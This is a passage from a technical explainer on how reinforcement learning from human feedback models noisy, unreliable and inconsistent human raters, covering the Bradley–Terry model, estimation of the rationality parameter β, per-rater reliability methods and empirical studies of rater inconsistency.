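If three options get 67, 24 and 9 percent of the choices and β is 1, the formula gives rewards of about 1, 0 and −1, which differ from 2, 1 and 0 only by a constant. The average error shrinks towards zero as choices accumulate, provided that the viewer's own estimates improve at the assumed rate. But the observer has to know β, and the formula cannot be used until the viewer has picked every option at least once, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The guaranteed accuracy is worst when an option has a very small share, because a few more or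 fewer choices then change its logarithm a lot.

Choices are therefore most informative about gaps at an intermediate level of noise. Suppose the true gap is 1 and the analyst knows β and has a hundred choices. The standard error of the estimated gap is about 1.0 at β = 0.2, where choices are nearly random. It falls to 0.23 at β = 1 and 0.16 at β = 3. At β = 10, errors are so rare that the hundred choices will almost certainly be unanimous, which makes the best-fitting gap infinite.

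These inferences assume that raters' errors follow the formula. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that noisy rationality is an odd account of human limitations, because a person who followed it perfectly would have to know every option's reward exactly and still fail to pick the best one.

### A test with three options

Analysts can check some of the formula's assumptions against the choices, because the formula implies that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B and B beats C 73 percent of the time each, the odds are 2.7 to 1 for each pair, so A should beat C at about 7.3 to 1, or 88 percent of the time. This prediction does not depend on the value of β, as long as β is the same for all three pairs. If raters pick A over C only 73 percent of the time, no assignment of rewards with a shared β can reproduce all three percentages.

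The test needs a fair amount of data. A hundred comparisons of each pair are enough to detect a true rate of 73 percent but not one of 84 percent, because chance alone typically moves the difference between the predicted and observed figures by about 5 points. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a formal test for whole datasets, on the grounds that the model's predictions and guarantees can't be trusted if the data violate its assumptions.

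Raters are most clearly inconsistent when their preferences run in a circle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such circles to raters giving the most weight to different qualities in different comparisons. A rater might prefer A to B because it is funnier, B to C because it rhymes better, and C to A because it is more hopeful.

Training produces a reward model even when no set of rewards matches the raters' choices exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest for the rewards whose predictions come closest to the raters' choice frequencies, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. The inferred rewards therefore depend on which pairs the developer collected. Suppose raters pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each 73 percent of the time. If the data contain the three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are all equal and the model predicts 50 percent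 for every pair. If the data contain no comparisons of A with C, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly and predicts that A will beat C 88 percent of the time, although raters usually pick C.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly whenever the winning and losing answers to a prompt come from two independent sources. For example, a developer could take every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one, without using a rater. The fitted reward would then measure how much more often the strong model writes a given answer than the weak one.

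### Measuring β on known rewards

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether it is worth measuring β instead of assuming that it is 1. In a calibration phase, they tell a person how many points everything is worth and ask her to act as if those were her preferences. Since the rewards are known, β is the only unknown, and they pick the value that makes her choices most probable. For a choice $c_h$ from a set $C$, this is

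$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_\beta \Big[\beta\, r(c_h) - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{\beta r(c)}\Big]$$

The best value of β is the one at which a noisily rational chooser would earn as much reward on average as the person did. A person who earns nearly the maximum gets a high β, and one who does no better than chance gets a β of 0.

Their simulations used a grid of 10 by 10 tiles in four colours, with a goal in one corner. Each reward function consisted of four numbers, one per colour, whose squares summed to one. This fixed the scale of the rewards, so rescaling them could not make up for a wrong β. The simulated person gave feedback five times on each of four known reward functions, and the robot estimated β from it. The person then gave feedback five times on an unknown reward function, and the robot used Bayes' rule to assign probabilities to 1,000 candidates.

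The estimates of β had a mean error of 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for emergency stops. Ghosal and colleagues also measured regret, the share of achievable reward that the robot lost by acting on the average of its inferred rewards. Regret ranges from 0, which is as good as knowing the true reward, to 1, which is no better than acting at random. When the feedback was very noisy, using the estimated β led to much lower regret than using the default β of 1, and worked about as well as using the true β. When the feedback was less noisy than the default assumed, using the default did little harm.

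Three propositions have been offered to explain why it is worse to set β too high than too low. One is that if the person makes no mistakes, the true reward function is a best fit for her choices whatever β the robot assumes. This is too strong as stated. If the true gap in reward between two options is 0.1, a correct choice has a probability of 52 percent at β = 1, but a reward function with a gap of 1 would give that choice 73 percent and so fit better. The true reward function does always make an error-free choice at least as probable as any other option.

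They also argue that the robot grows more confident as the assumed β rises. At β = 0 its beliefs do not change, and at very high values it treats the person's choices as error-free. The remaining proposition is that if the person picks an option that is worse than the best one by Δ, the probability of that choice under the true reward function is at most $e^{-\beta\Delta}$. For an option 2 points worse than the best, this limit is 14 percent at β = 1, 0.2 percent at β = 3 and about two in a billion at β = 10. A robot that assumes a high β will therefore reject the true reward function in favour of almost any other that makes the mistake look correct.

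The same asymmetry appears in the example of the two poems. If the rater's true β is 0.2 and the analyst assumes 3, the worse poem will win at least three of the four trials about 24 percent of the time, and the analyst will then be at least 99.8 percent sure of the wrong answer. If her true β is 3 and the analyst assumes 0.2, she will usually pick the better poem all four times, but the analyst will be only 69 percent sure that it is better. This is too cautious, but more choices will correct it.

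Ghosal and colleagues advise anyone who cannot estimate β accurately to err on the low side. However, underestimating β made the inferred reward values less accurate in the grid simulations, even though the robot behaved about as well. Underestimation can also lead a robot to request the wrong kind of feedback.

### When the errors are not random

People also err in ways that noisy rationality does not describe, so Ghosal and colleagues simulated three biases in demonstrations. A myopic person gives too little weight to later rewards, a person with extremal bias attends mainly to the most intense moments, and an optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes. The robot had no model of these biases and could only adjust β.

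Measuring β reduced regret for myopia and extremal bias, but not for optimism. With myopia and extremal bias combined, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the measured β, and 0.05 for a robot that knew the biases exactly (standard errors were around 0.1). A biased person earns less than the maximum reward in the calibration phase, so she gets a lower β, and the robot gives less weight to everything she does. This reduces the effect of her errors but doesn't correct their direction. It also explains why much of the benefit doesn't require calibration. When the simulated person was myopic, assuming β = 0.5 brought the default method closer to the measured one, and assuming β = 5 made it worse.

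Optimism was harder partly because the best-fitting β varied a lot between reward functions, so a value measured on known rewards was often wrong for the unknown one. At some extreme levels of bias, all the candidate reward functions explained the person's behaviour about equally well, and the robot could not identify the true one with any β. This happened even with severe myopia, which noisy rationality fitted closely, so the robot could predict the person's behaviour well without identifying what she wanted.

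### When comparisons tell more than demonstrations

A person giving a demonstration picks one course of action from a huge number, instead of one from two as in a comparison. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons only when β was high. At low β, the robot learned more from comparisons, even when the person was equally noisy at both.

They explain this with a simplified example in which a few extreme options would reveal a lot about the person's preferences and many mild ones would reveal little. A noisy demonstrator will usually end up with a mild option because there are more of them. In a comparison, the robot can put two extreme options side by side and force an informative choice. But the two options may differ in a way she doesn't care about, in which case her answer reveals nothing about her preferences. In their example, comparisons became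 less informative than demonstrations at around β = 1, but that threshold depends on the numbers of options and preferences. If the robot already knows what matters to her and only needs to find out whether she likes or dislikes it, comparisons are better at every β.

A robot that chooses which feedback to request uses β twice, once to pick the question and once to interpret the answer. Which use matters more depends on the errors in β. In one simulation, comparisons were very reliable (β = 10) and demonstrations were nearly random (β = 0.1), but the robot assumed β = 1 for both. Correcting these values helped mainly because the robot then asked for comparisons. In another simulation, the robot assumed β = 10 for feedback whose true β was between 0.1 and 1, and correct values helped more with interpreting answers than with picking questions.

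Ghosal and colleagues then ran a study with seven people. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions shown on the screen. To make the demonstrations hard, the researchers had participants steer with the arrow keys at six steps per second, and the marker kept sliding in its last direction if they pressed nothing. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each colour. The researchers measured β on four of a person's reward functions and tested the robot on the fifth, which gave 35 trials in total.

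The measured β gave better results than the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and the improvement was especially large when the robot selected its own questions (p = 0.0001). Using the measured β made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where participants made few mistakes. The study supports measuring β when one kind of feedback is much harder to give than another, as it was here by design. But the 35 trials came from only seven people, so they were not independent and the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

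Calibration is also harder outside the laboratory. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on giving the person a known reward function to follow, which is feasible with coloured tiles. A developer could ask raters which of two goldfish poems has more words and measure how often they get it right, but their β for counting words may be quite different from their β for judging poems. Ghosal and colleagues also mention estimating β from ordinary feedback by averaging over all the rewards the person might have. This doesn't require a known reward, but it can work only if something else fixes the scale of the rewards, such as their rule that the squares of the four colour values sum to one.

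## Raters of unequal reliability

Developers often buy comparisons from crowdsourcing platforms, where some raters read both poems carefully and others click through as fast as they can. The standard loss for reward models treats all of them as equally reliable. A more realistic model gives each rater $s$ her own rationality parameter:

$$P_s(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_s\,(r(A)-r(B))\big)$$

Platforms usually look for careless raters by mixing in gold questions, to which they already know the answers. This costs money, and questions of taste, such as which of two poems is better, have no answer key. But raters' ordinary choices also contain evidence of their reliability. If raters share the same preferences, careful ones tend to agree with one another more often than careless ones agree with anyone.

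### Estimating rewards and reliabilities together

The problem is circular. An analyst needs to know which poems are better to work out which raters to trust, and needs to know which raters to trust to work out which poems are better. The usual solution is to start with a guess and alternate:

1. Give every rater the same β.
2. Find the rewards that make all the choices most probable, given these values of β.
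3. For each rater, find the β that makes her own choices most probable, given these rewards.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose that in each of two pairs of poems, one poem is better by 2. A careful rater with β = 1 picks the better poem 88 percent of the time, and a hurried rater with β = 0.2 picks it 60 percent of the time. The careful rater judges the first pair 90 times and the second pair 10 times, and the hurried rater does the opposite. In their pooled choices, the better poem wins 85 percent of the time in the first pair but only 63 percent in the second. A model with a single β would estimate the gap to be 3.3 times as large in the first pair. The table shows how alternating corrects this, assuming that the choices match the percentages exactly.

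| Round | First gap divided by second gap | Careful rater's β divided by hurried rater's β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| Final | 1 | 5 |

After the first round, the analyst knows that the hurried rater is less reliable, so the careful rater's ten judgments of the second pair count for more. When two poems are close in value, the information in a comparison grows with the square of β, so about 25 comparisons by the hurried rater would be needed to match one by the careful rater.

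Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use this method with a starting β of 0.8 for everyone. In step 3, they update each rater's β with the formula

$$\beta_s = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2}$$

where $d_i$ is the winner's estimated reward minus the loser's in her $i$-th comparison, and $\kappa_i$ is a weight of at most 1/4 based on the previous round's estimates. If she usually picks the option with the higher estimated reward, the sum on top is large. If her choices have nothing to do with the rewards, the positive and negative terms cancel out and her β is close to 0. In practice they also add a term to the denominator that pulls β towards 0 for raters with few comparisons. No round of the procedure makes the recorded choices less probable, but it can settle on a solution that isn't the best one overall.

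### What fixes the scale, and how raters must overlap

Choices don't determine the zero point or the unit of reward, so after each round Shejole and colleagues shift the rewards to average zero, rescale them so that their squares average one, and adjust the β values to compensate. The resulting β measures a rater's reliability only relative to the other raters. Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues had already made this point in *Relatively Rational* (2024), where they found that choices reveal the ratios between raters' β values without any calibration data, provided that all the raters share the same rewards.

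Estimating an absolute β still requires a calibration reward. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* uses money as that reward, attaching different payments to the options and estimating each person's β from how strongly her choices respond to the difference in payment.

The raters' comparisons also have to overlap. Suppose one rater compares only poems A and B, and another compares only B and C. If the second rater's choices are less consistent, the analyst can't tell whether she is careless or B and C are closer in value. It would help if both raters judged one of the pairs, or if a third rater judged both pairs. Raters can also be compared without sharing a pair if their comparisons form a loop. When one rater has judged A against B and B against C, the analyst can use her choices to predict how often an equally reliable rater would pick A over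 C, then compare that prediction with another rater's choices between A and C.

Comparisons by raters with a β of 0 don't count towards the chain of comparisons that must connect all the options. In RLHF, most of the overlap would have to come from the reward model, which pools judgments across similar answers. Shejole and colleagues instead estimate a separate reward for each option and leave rewards based on content to future work.

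The paper proves that each round's solution is close to the best one for that round, but only under demanding conditions. The number of comparisons has to grow with the number of raters times the number of options, and in the larger of the paper's two real datasets, that product is about 150 times the number of comparisons. The proof also limits rewards to between −0.1 and 0.1, so even a rater with β = 1 would never pick the better option more than 55 percent of the time. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

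### Raters who pick the worse option

A rater who picks the worse poem more often than the better one gets a negative β. She may have misread the question as asking which poem is worse, or she may be sabotaging the data. At β = −1 and a gap of 1, she picks the better poem only 27 percent of the time. She is as informative as a rater with β = 1 if the analyst knows to reverse her choices. Reversing them is risky, though, because someone who consistently wants something different from the other raters can also get a negative β.

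An analyst can't tell from choices alone which raters are picking the worse options, because changing the sign of every reward and every β leaves the choice probabilities the same. A group of honest raters with a few saboteurs therefore looks the same as a group of saboteurs with a few honest raters. The analyst has to assume that the honest raters outweigh the saboteurs.

Shejole and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 100 options, 500 raters and between 2,000 and 100,000 comparisons. When they drew each rater's β evenly from −1 to 1, the plain Bradley–Terry model did badly however many comparisons it had, because half of these raters preferred the worse options and largely cancelled out the other half. When β ranged from 0 to 1 and comparisons were scarce, the plain model did better than joint estimation. At 2,000 comparisons, each rater contributes only four, which is far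 too few to estimate her reliability.

The improvement was small on real data. In one dataset, 4,091 people made about 250,000 judgments of which of two faces looked older, which the researchers could check against the actual ages of the people pictured. The plain model put 79.0 percent of pairs in the right order, and joint estimation 79.2 percent. The people who collected the data had already removed raters who failed gold questions with large age differences, so there were probably few bad raters left to find. On a smaller dataset, in which 624 people compared the difficulty of reading passages, accuracy rose from 68.0 to 69.6 percent. Crowd-BT, an older method from 2013 that assumes each rater reverses a fixed share of her choices, did slightly better at 70.0 percent.

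The method made a bigger difference when Shejole and colleagues added fake raters to the face data. Some fakes chose at random, some always picked the same side of the screen, and some reversed the right answer. As fakes grew to 44 percent of all raters, the plain model's ranking became much worse, while rankings from methods that estimate a β for each rater worsened the least.

### Poor judgment and random answers

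A low β describes a rater who has trouble telling similar options apart but rarely gets an easy comparison wrong. Other raters judge well when they pay attention, but don't always pay attention. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, model this second kind of unreliability. Rater $s$ follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability $q_s$ and otherwise flips a coin:

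$$P_s(A \succ B) = q_s\,\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) + \frac{1-q_s}{2}$$

The table compares a rater who has β = 0.5 with one who has β = 1 but answers at random half the time.

| Reward gap | Better option chosen at β = 0.5 | Better option chosen with half the answers random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 56% |
| 2 | 73% | 69% |
| 6 | 95% | 75% |

Easy pairs, unlike close ones, can show which kind of rater someone is. In twenty comparisons with a gap of 6, the rater with β = 0.5 would get about nineteen right and the half-random rater about fifteen. Gold questions with obvious answers therefore catch inattentive raters well, but careful raters with poor judgment still pass them.

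The two models also treat a surprising choice differently. Suppose the current rewards imply that an attentive rater would pick A over B 95 percent of the time, and a rater with $q$ = 0.5 picks A. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she was paying attention is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.66$$

If she picks B instead, the probability is only 0.09. Aczel and colleagues use these probabilities as weights when they update the rewards, so an odd choice on an easy pair counts for little. They then set each rater's $q$ to her average weight, adjusted by a prior that assumes most raters are fairly attentive. Since $q$ can't be negative, the model can ignore a rater who usually picks the worse option, but it can't reverse her choices.

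The researchers tested the model on several datasets, including a new one in which 112 people judged which of two compressed images looked more like the original. Fifty of these people had passed tests of their eyesight and displays, and the other 62 had not been tested. The researchers drew 10,000 random resamples of the raters and counted how often each model's top-ranked compression method matched the official leaderboard's.

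| Raters | Plain Bradley–Terry | With rater quality |
|---|---|---|
| Screened (50) | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Unscreened (62) | 23.6% | 61.4% |
| All (112) | 75.3% | 99.3% |

With the rater-quality model, using everyone's choices worked about as well as screening. However, the models' overall rankings were almost equally accurate, so the gain was mostly in identifying the winner. Some of that gain may have come from the choice of prior. In a further test on all 112 raters, the plain model found the winner at least 99.5 percent of the time when given a stronger prior that pulled the methods' scores closer together, though its overall ranking got slightly worse. The researchers disclose that two of them worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells such rating services and paid for the image study.

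Where all the raters were careful, estimating their quality made little difference. Aczel and colleagues also report that raters with higher estimated quality agreed more with the final ranking (a correlation of 0.72 in the unscreened group). This is weak evidence that the estimates measure quality, because the model calculates them from agreement.

### Severe raters

Instead of comparing two answers, a rater may give each one a thumbs up or a thumbs down. She then needs a standard for what counts as good enough, and some people's standards are higher than others'. Psychometricians, who study tests and grading, call this severity and treat it separately from inconsistency. If rater $s$ has the threshold $t_s$, a simple model is

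$$P_s(\text{thumbs up for } A) = \sigma\big(\beta_s\,(r(A)-t_s)\big)$$

Suppose a lenient rater has a threshold of 0, a severe rater has a threshold of 2, and both have β = 1. An answer with a reward of 1 gets a thumbs up from the lenient rater 73 percent of the time and from the severe rater 27 percent of the time. The two raters are equally consistent, and once the analyst knows their thresholds, their ratings of this answer are equally informative. To tell severity from noise, the analyst has to compare a rater's ratings of answers of different quality. The severe rater would approve an answer with a reward of 3 73 percent of the time, whereas someone rating at random would approve good and bad answers equally often.

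*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) also models a rating as a comparison with a threshold, but it treats uncertainty about the threshold as part of the noise. This is simpler than estimating a threshold for each rater, but it makes raters with different standards look noisier than they are.

A rater's severity has no effect when they compare two answers, because the same threshold applies to both and cancels out. It does matter if a developer builds comparisons from different raters' scores. If one rater gives poem A four points and another gives poem B three, poem B may just have had the harsher rater. Even when one rater compares both poems, the comparison can't show whether either is any good.

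### Choosing whom to ask

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that a developer who knows each rater's β can sometimes learn more by asking a less reliable rater. Suppose the developer knows that poem A is better than poem B, but not whether the gap is 0.5 or 2. A rater with β = 10 would pick A more than 99 percent of the time in either case, so the developer would learn almost nothing about the gap from her answer. A rater with β = 1 would pick A 62 percent of the time if the gap were 0.5 and 88 percent if it were 2, so her answers help to tell the two cases apart.

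If the developer doesn't yet know which poem is better, the first rater is far more useful. When the gap is 1, a single answer from her almost settles which poem is better, while an answer from the second rater changes the odds by a factor of only 2.7. It makes sense to start with reliable raters to learn the order, then use less reliable ones to learn the sizes of the gaps.

Barnett and colleagues automate this choice. For each available rater, their algorithm calculates how far off its beliefs about the reward would be after receiving her answer, averaged over the possible rewards and answers. It then selects the rater with the lowest expected error. They tested it in a simulation of learning the weights people place on a restaurant's cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options, using 21 raters with β between 0 and 4 and 100 questions per run. The algorithm's estimates of the weights were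 more accurate than those from always asking the most reliable rater or picking raters at random, and it gradually moved to raters with lower β.

In this simulation, the algorithm knew every rater's β exactly, all the raters had the same preferences, and the restaurants in each question were chosen at random. A developer who can choose the questions could probably get much of the same benefit by giving reliable raters closer comparisons, since the probability of each choice depends only on β multiplied by the gap in value between the options.

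The advantage of less reliable raters also depends on the kind of unreliability. Raters with a low β are useful because they make more mistakes when the gap between the options is small than when it is large. A distracted rater answers some questions at random, whatever the gap. This can only remove information, so a distracted rater is never more useful than an otherwise identical attentive one.

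### When reliability varies between comparisons

The same person may judge short poems well and long legal explanations badly. A single choice isn't enough to estimate how reliable it was, so a model that gives each comparison its own reliability has to predict that reliability from other information, such as the content of the answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, for example, lowers β where a cognitive bias seems likely.

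Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, instead estimate the probability that each recorded choice is the reverse of what the rater intended. They assume that her intention follows the Bradley–Terry model and that something outside it, such as a distraction, then sometimes flips the label. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability of $p$ before any flipping, and the chance of a flip is ε, the probability of the record is

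$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

This is the same as the coin-flip model with $q = 1 - 2\varepsilon$, because half of random answers are right by luck. A 10 percent chance of a flip therefore has the same effect as answering at random 20 percent of the time.

Xu and colleagues predict ε from three features of each pair of answers. The first is the length of the answers, because long ones are tiring to read. The second is how predictable the text is to the language model, because unusual text tends to be harder to understand. The third is the language model's estimate of the answers' rewards, including how far apart they are. They train the predictor of ε alongside the language model, using a version of direct preference optimization.

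Training normally adjusts the language model more when it finds the recorded choice surprising. With flips, this adjustment is multiplied by

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon}$$

At ε = 0.2, a comparison keeps 73 percent of its usual influence on training if the model assigns the recorded winner a 90 percent probability of winning, and 23 percent if it assigns a 10 percent probability. At ε = 0.5 the comparison has no influence, and above 0.5 training favours the answer recorded as the loser.

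This can correct real labelling mistakes, but it can also override a rater who was right. The estimate of ε depends partly on the language model's own scores, so wrong scores may lead to dismissing the comparisons that could have corrected them. The predictor also can't represent raters' preference for longer answers. Its length features are the average length of the two answers and the size of the difference in their lengths, and both stay the same if the answers swap places. It can therefore learn that raters make more mistakes on long answers, but not that their mistakes favour the longer one.

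## How inconsistent human raters are

Estimating reliability from agreement with other raters can't show whether an unusual rater is careless or simply has different tastes. Asking her the same question twice can help. If she picks poem A over poem B with probability $p$, and her two choices are independent, she gives the same answer both times with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If a rater compares the same two options twice and independently chooses the first option with probability $p$ each time, she gives the same answer both times with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. This is 50 percent at $p$ = 0.5, 68 percent at $p$ = 0.8 and 82 percent at $p$ = 0.9. Two raters with the same $p$ agree as often as each agrees with herself. If raters agree with themselves more than with one another, either they have lasting differences or they remember their earlier answers.

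Few studies measure both how well raters agree with each other and how well they agree with themselves, and those that do seldom involve preferences. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. When they later rated the same pair in reverse order, their ratings never moved by more than one point, but the correlation between different raters was only 0.47 for overall similarity. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labeled techniques of social influence in two rounds. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.32 between raters and 0.44 between each rater's own two rounds. These raters therefore disagreed substantially both with each other and with their own earlier labels, although some may have changed their labels because they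 had improved with practice.

Most preference datasets show only disagreement between raters. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected three experts' judgments on each of 5,651 pairs, and two experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time. The paper treats this as a practical upper limit on how well any model trained on the judgments can predict them, but the true limit may be higher. Two experts disagree whenever exactly one of them picks the less popular answer, whereas a model that always predicts the more popular answer is wrong only when the expert it is predicting picks the other one. If experts split about 83 to 17 on every pair, they agree with each other about 71 percent of the time, but the model matches 83 percent of their choices. The limit is as low as 71 percent only if experts split evenly on some pairs and are unanimous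 on all the others.

### Repeating the same comparison

Asking a rater the same questions more than once can test three assumptions behind noisy rationality. The first is that her rewards stay the same between occasions. The second is that her errors become rarer as the gap in reward between the options grows. The third is that her errors are independent, so they average out over many choices.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a small test of the second assumption. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one of the answers drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time, as expected for raters with $p$ = 0.8. The rate was 74 percent where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59 percent where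 they had called it "slightly better".

Noisy rationality predicts a difference in this direction, but with only 46 comparisons in one group and 29 in the other, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six. Because consistency was low, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the "much better" judgments. This removes noise, but also the close comparisons, which help show how large the gaps are.

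*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with moral choices. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. The results cover 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions within two weeks.

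On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone flipping a coin would do so about 34 to 38 percent of the time, rather than 50, because the usual answer is whichever came up more often in six to ten attempts. On the hardest comparisons, people were therefore about halfway between perfect consistency and guessing.

Keswani and colleagues also tested whether errors become rarer as the gap grows. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices in the comparisons that were not repeated, then used it to estimate the gap in the six that were. People changed their answers more often when the estimated gap was smaller. This is fairly good evidence for the assumption, because the gap estimates did not use the repeated answers. However, they fitted a straight line, so the analysis supports the direction of the effect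 but not the exact logistic curve.

People were also less consistent when they weighed more factors and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise. But noisy rationality predicts more errors on difficult comparisons, so the link between inconsistency and difficulty supports the model. Their evidence against stable rewards comes from changes over time.

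They looked for such changes by fitting a separate model to each person's choices in each session and comparing the models' predictions. The predictions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Sixty noisy choices can't determine eight weights precisely, so the models would differ somewhat even if nobody had changed. But this imprecision alone would not make distant sessions differ more than neighbouring ones.

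A second check was to train a model on one session and test it on later ones. If a person is noisy but her rewards are stable, the model's error rate should stay flat. Among the 153 people who scored low on both measures of stability, the error rate rose over time for models trained on session 1, 3 or 4. It also rose for models trained on session 2, but that rise was not quite significant. For this group, a fixed reward function seems to be a poor assumption even over two weeks.

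When people's answers change, it is harder to say which ones a developer should use. Many of the more consistent participants relied on fewer factors in later sessions. If they were getting tired, their early answers are better evidence of what they value, but if they were working out what mattered to them, the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers can't settle this from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

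### Answers with no preference behind them

A rater's rewards can be unstable because she had no preference before she was asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is common in RLHF data, drawing on two ideas from behavioural science. The first is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave what looked like random answers. The second is the constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. She does care about something, but her answer may change if the question brings other considerations to mind.

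Both ideas challenge the assumption that rewards are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for evidence in two datasets of scores, on scales that start at 0 or 1 and end at 100. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on live conversations with 21 language models. In *PluriHarms* (2026), raters in the United States judged how harmful prompts were, without seeing any answers.

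The researchers used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, then paired prompts with similar lists. The two lists had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM, which contains exact repeats, and at least 0.7 in PluriHarms, which does not. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if the same rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the changes in a rater's scores. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 percent) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7 percent) in PluriHarms.

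These percentages may partly reflect differences between the answers being rated, so they shouldn't be read as rates of rater error. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers from the language model. In the other 71, people rated different answers to similar or identical prompts, and may have had good reason to score them differently. In a wider pool of about 44,000 pairs, described in an appendix, 55 percent were inconsistent. That figure was almost the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones, which suggests that the answers accounted for much of the variation.

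The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each of which nearly all of the 100 raters scored. One researcher judged that three pairs made the same request in different words and that the other four differed in how harmful they were. In those four, a gap of 15 points could be correct. The three equivalent pairs are a better test:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
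|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Individual raters were about equally inconsistent on the last two pairs. On the security pair, their changes cancelled out on average, as they should if errors are independent. On the reactor pair, however, the first wording scored 15 points higher on average, and collecting more ratings would not remove that difference. The difference is an error only if the two requests are equivalent, and a rater could reasonably find "ignoring alarms" worse than a plan to maximize power output.

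A rater's scores can also change without changing their comparisons, since a rater who is harsher on Thursday than on Monday would still pick the same poem from each pair.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 PRISM cases in which a rater gave different scores to the same answer from the same language model. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement failures such as misreading, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored a standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which they called a non-attitude. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, which they called a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

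All 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with, so the proportions do not show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset. The classification also depended partly on the subject of the conversation, which helps explain why all the inconsistent ratings of greetings and other generic exchanges were classed as non-attitudes. The researchers acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical in the data.

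### Are inconsistent raters more permissive?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistent raters in PluriHarms judged prompts to be less harmful. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average score was −0.65. If so, errors would tend to lower harm scores, and averaging across raters would make the results more permissive.

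This analysis measures inconsistency differently from the 15-point test. It divides the variance of each rater's scores within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variance her scores would have across a random selection of prompts. A low ratio means she scores all the prompts in a theme alike. But prompts in the same theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are, so a careful rater who separates mild requests from severe ones may get a higher ratio than one who gives nearly everything about self-harm a score of 100. The link may therefore partly reflect how finely people distinguish between prompts.

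The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation that drew five raters at a time and labeled a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Seventeen prompts changed label when the simulation drew from only the more consistent half of raters instead of all of them, and 11 changed when it drew from only the less consistent half. If the 18.6 percent is the sum of these two counts, there are about 150 prompts, and filtering out inconsistent raters flips only about 11 percent of them. Removing a random half of the raters would also flip some labels, but the paper doesn't report how many.

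Filtering may change the labels without improving them. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered data, and they say whether filtering would improve one is an open question. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so developers could not easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

### Choice blindness

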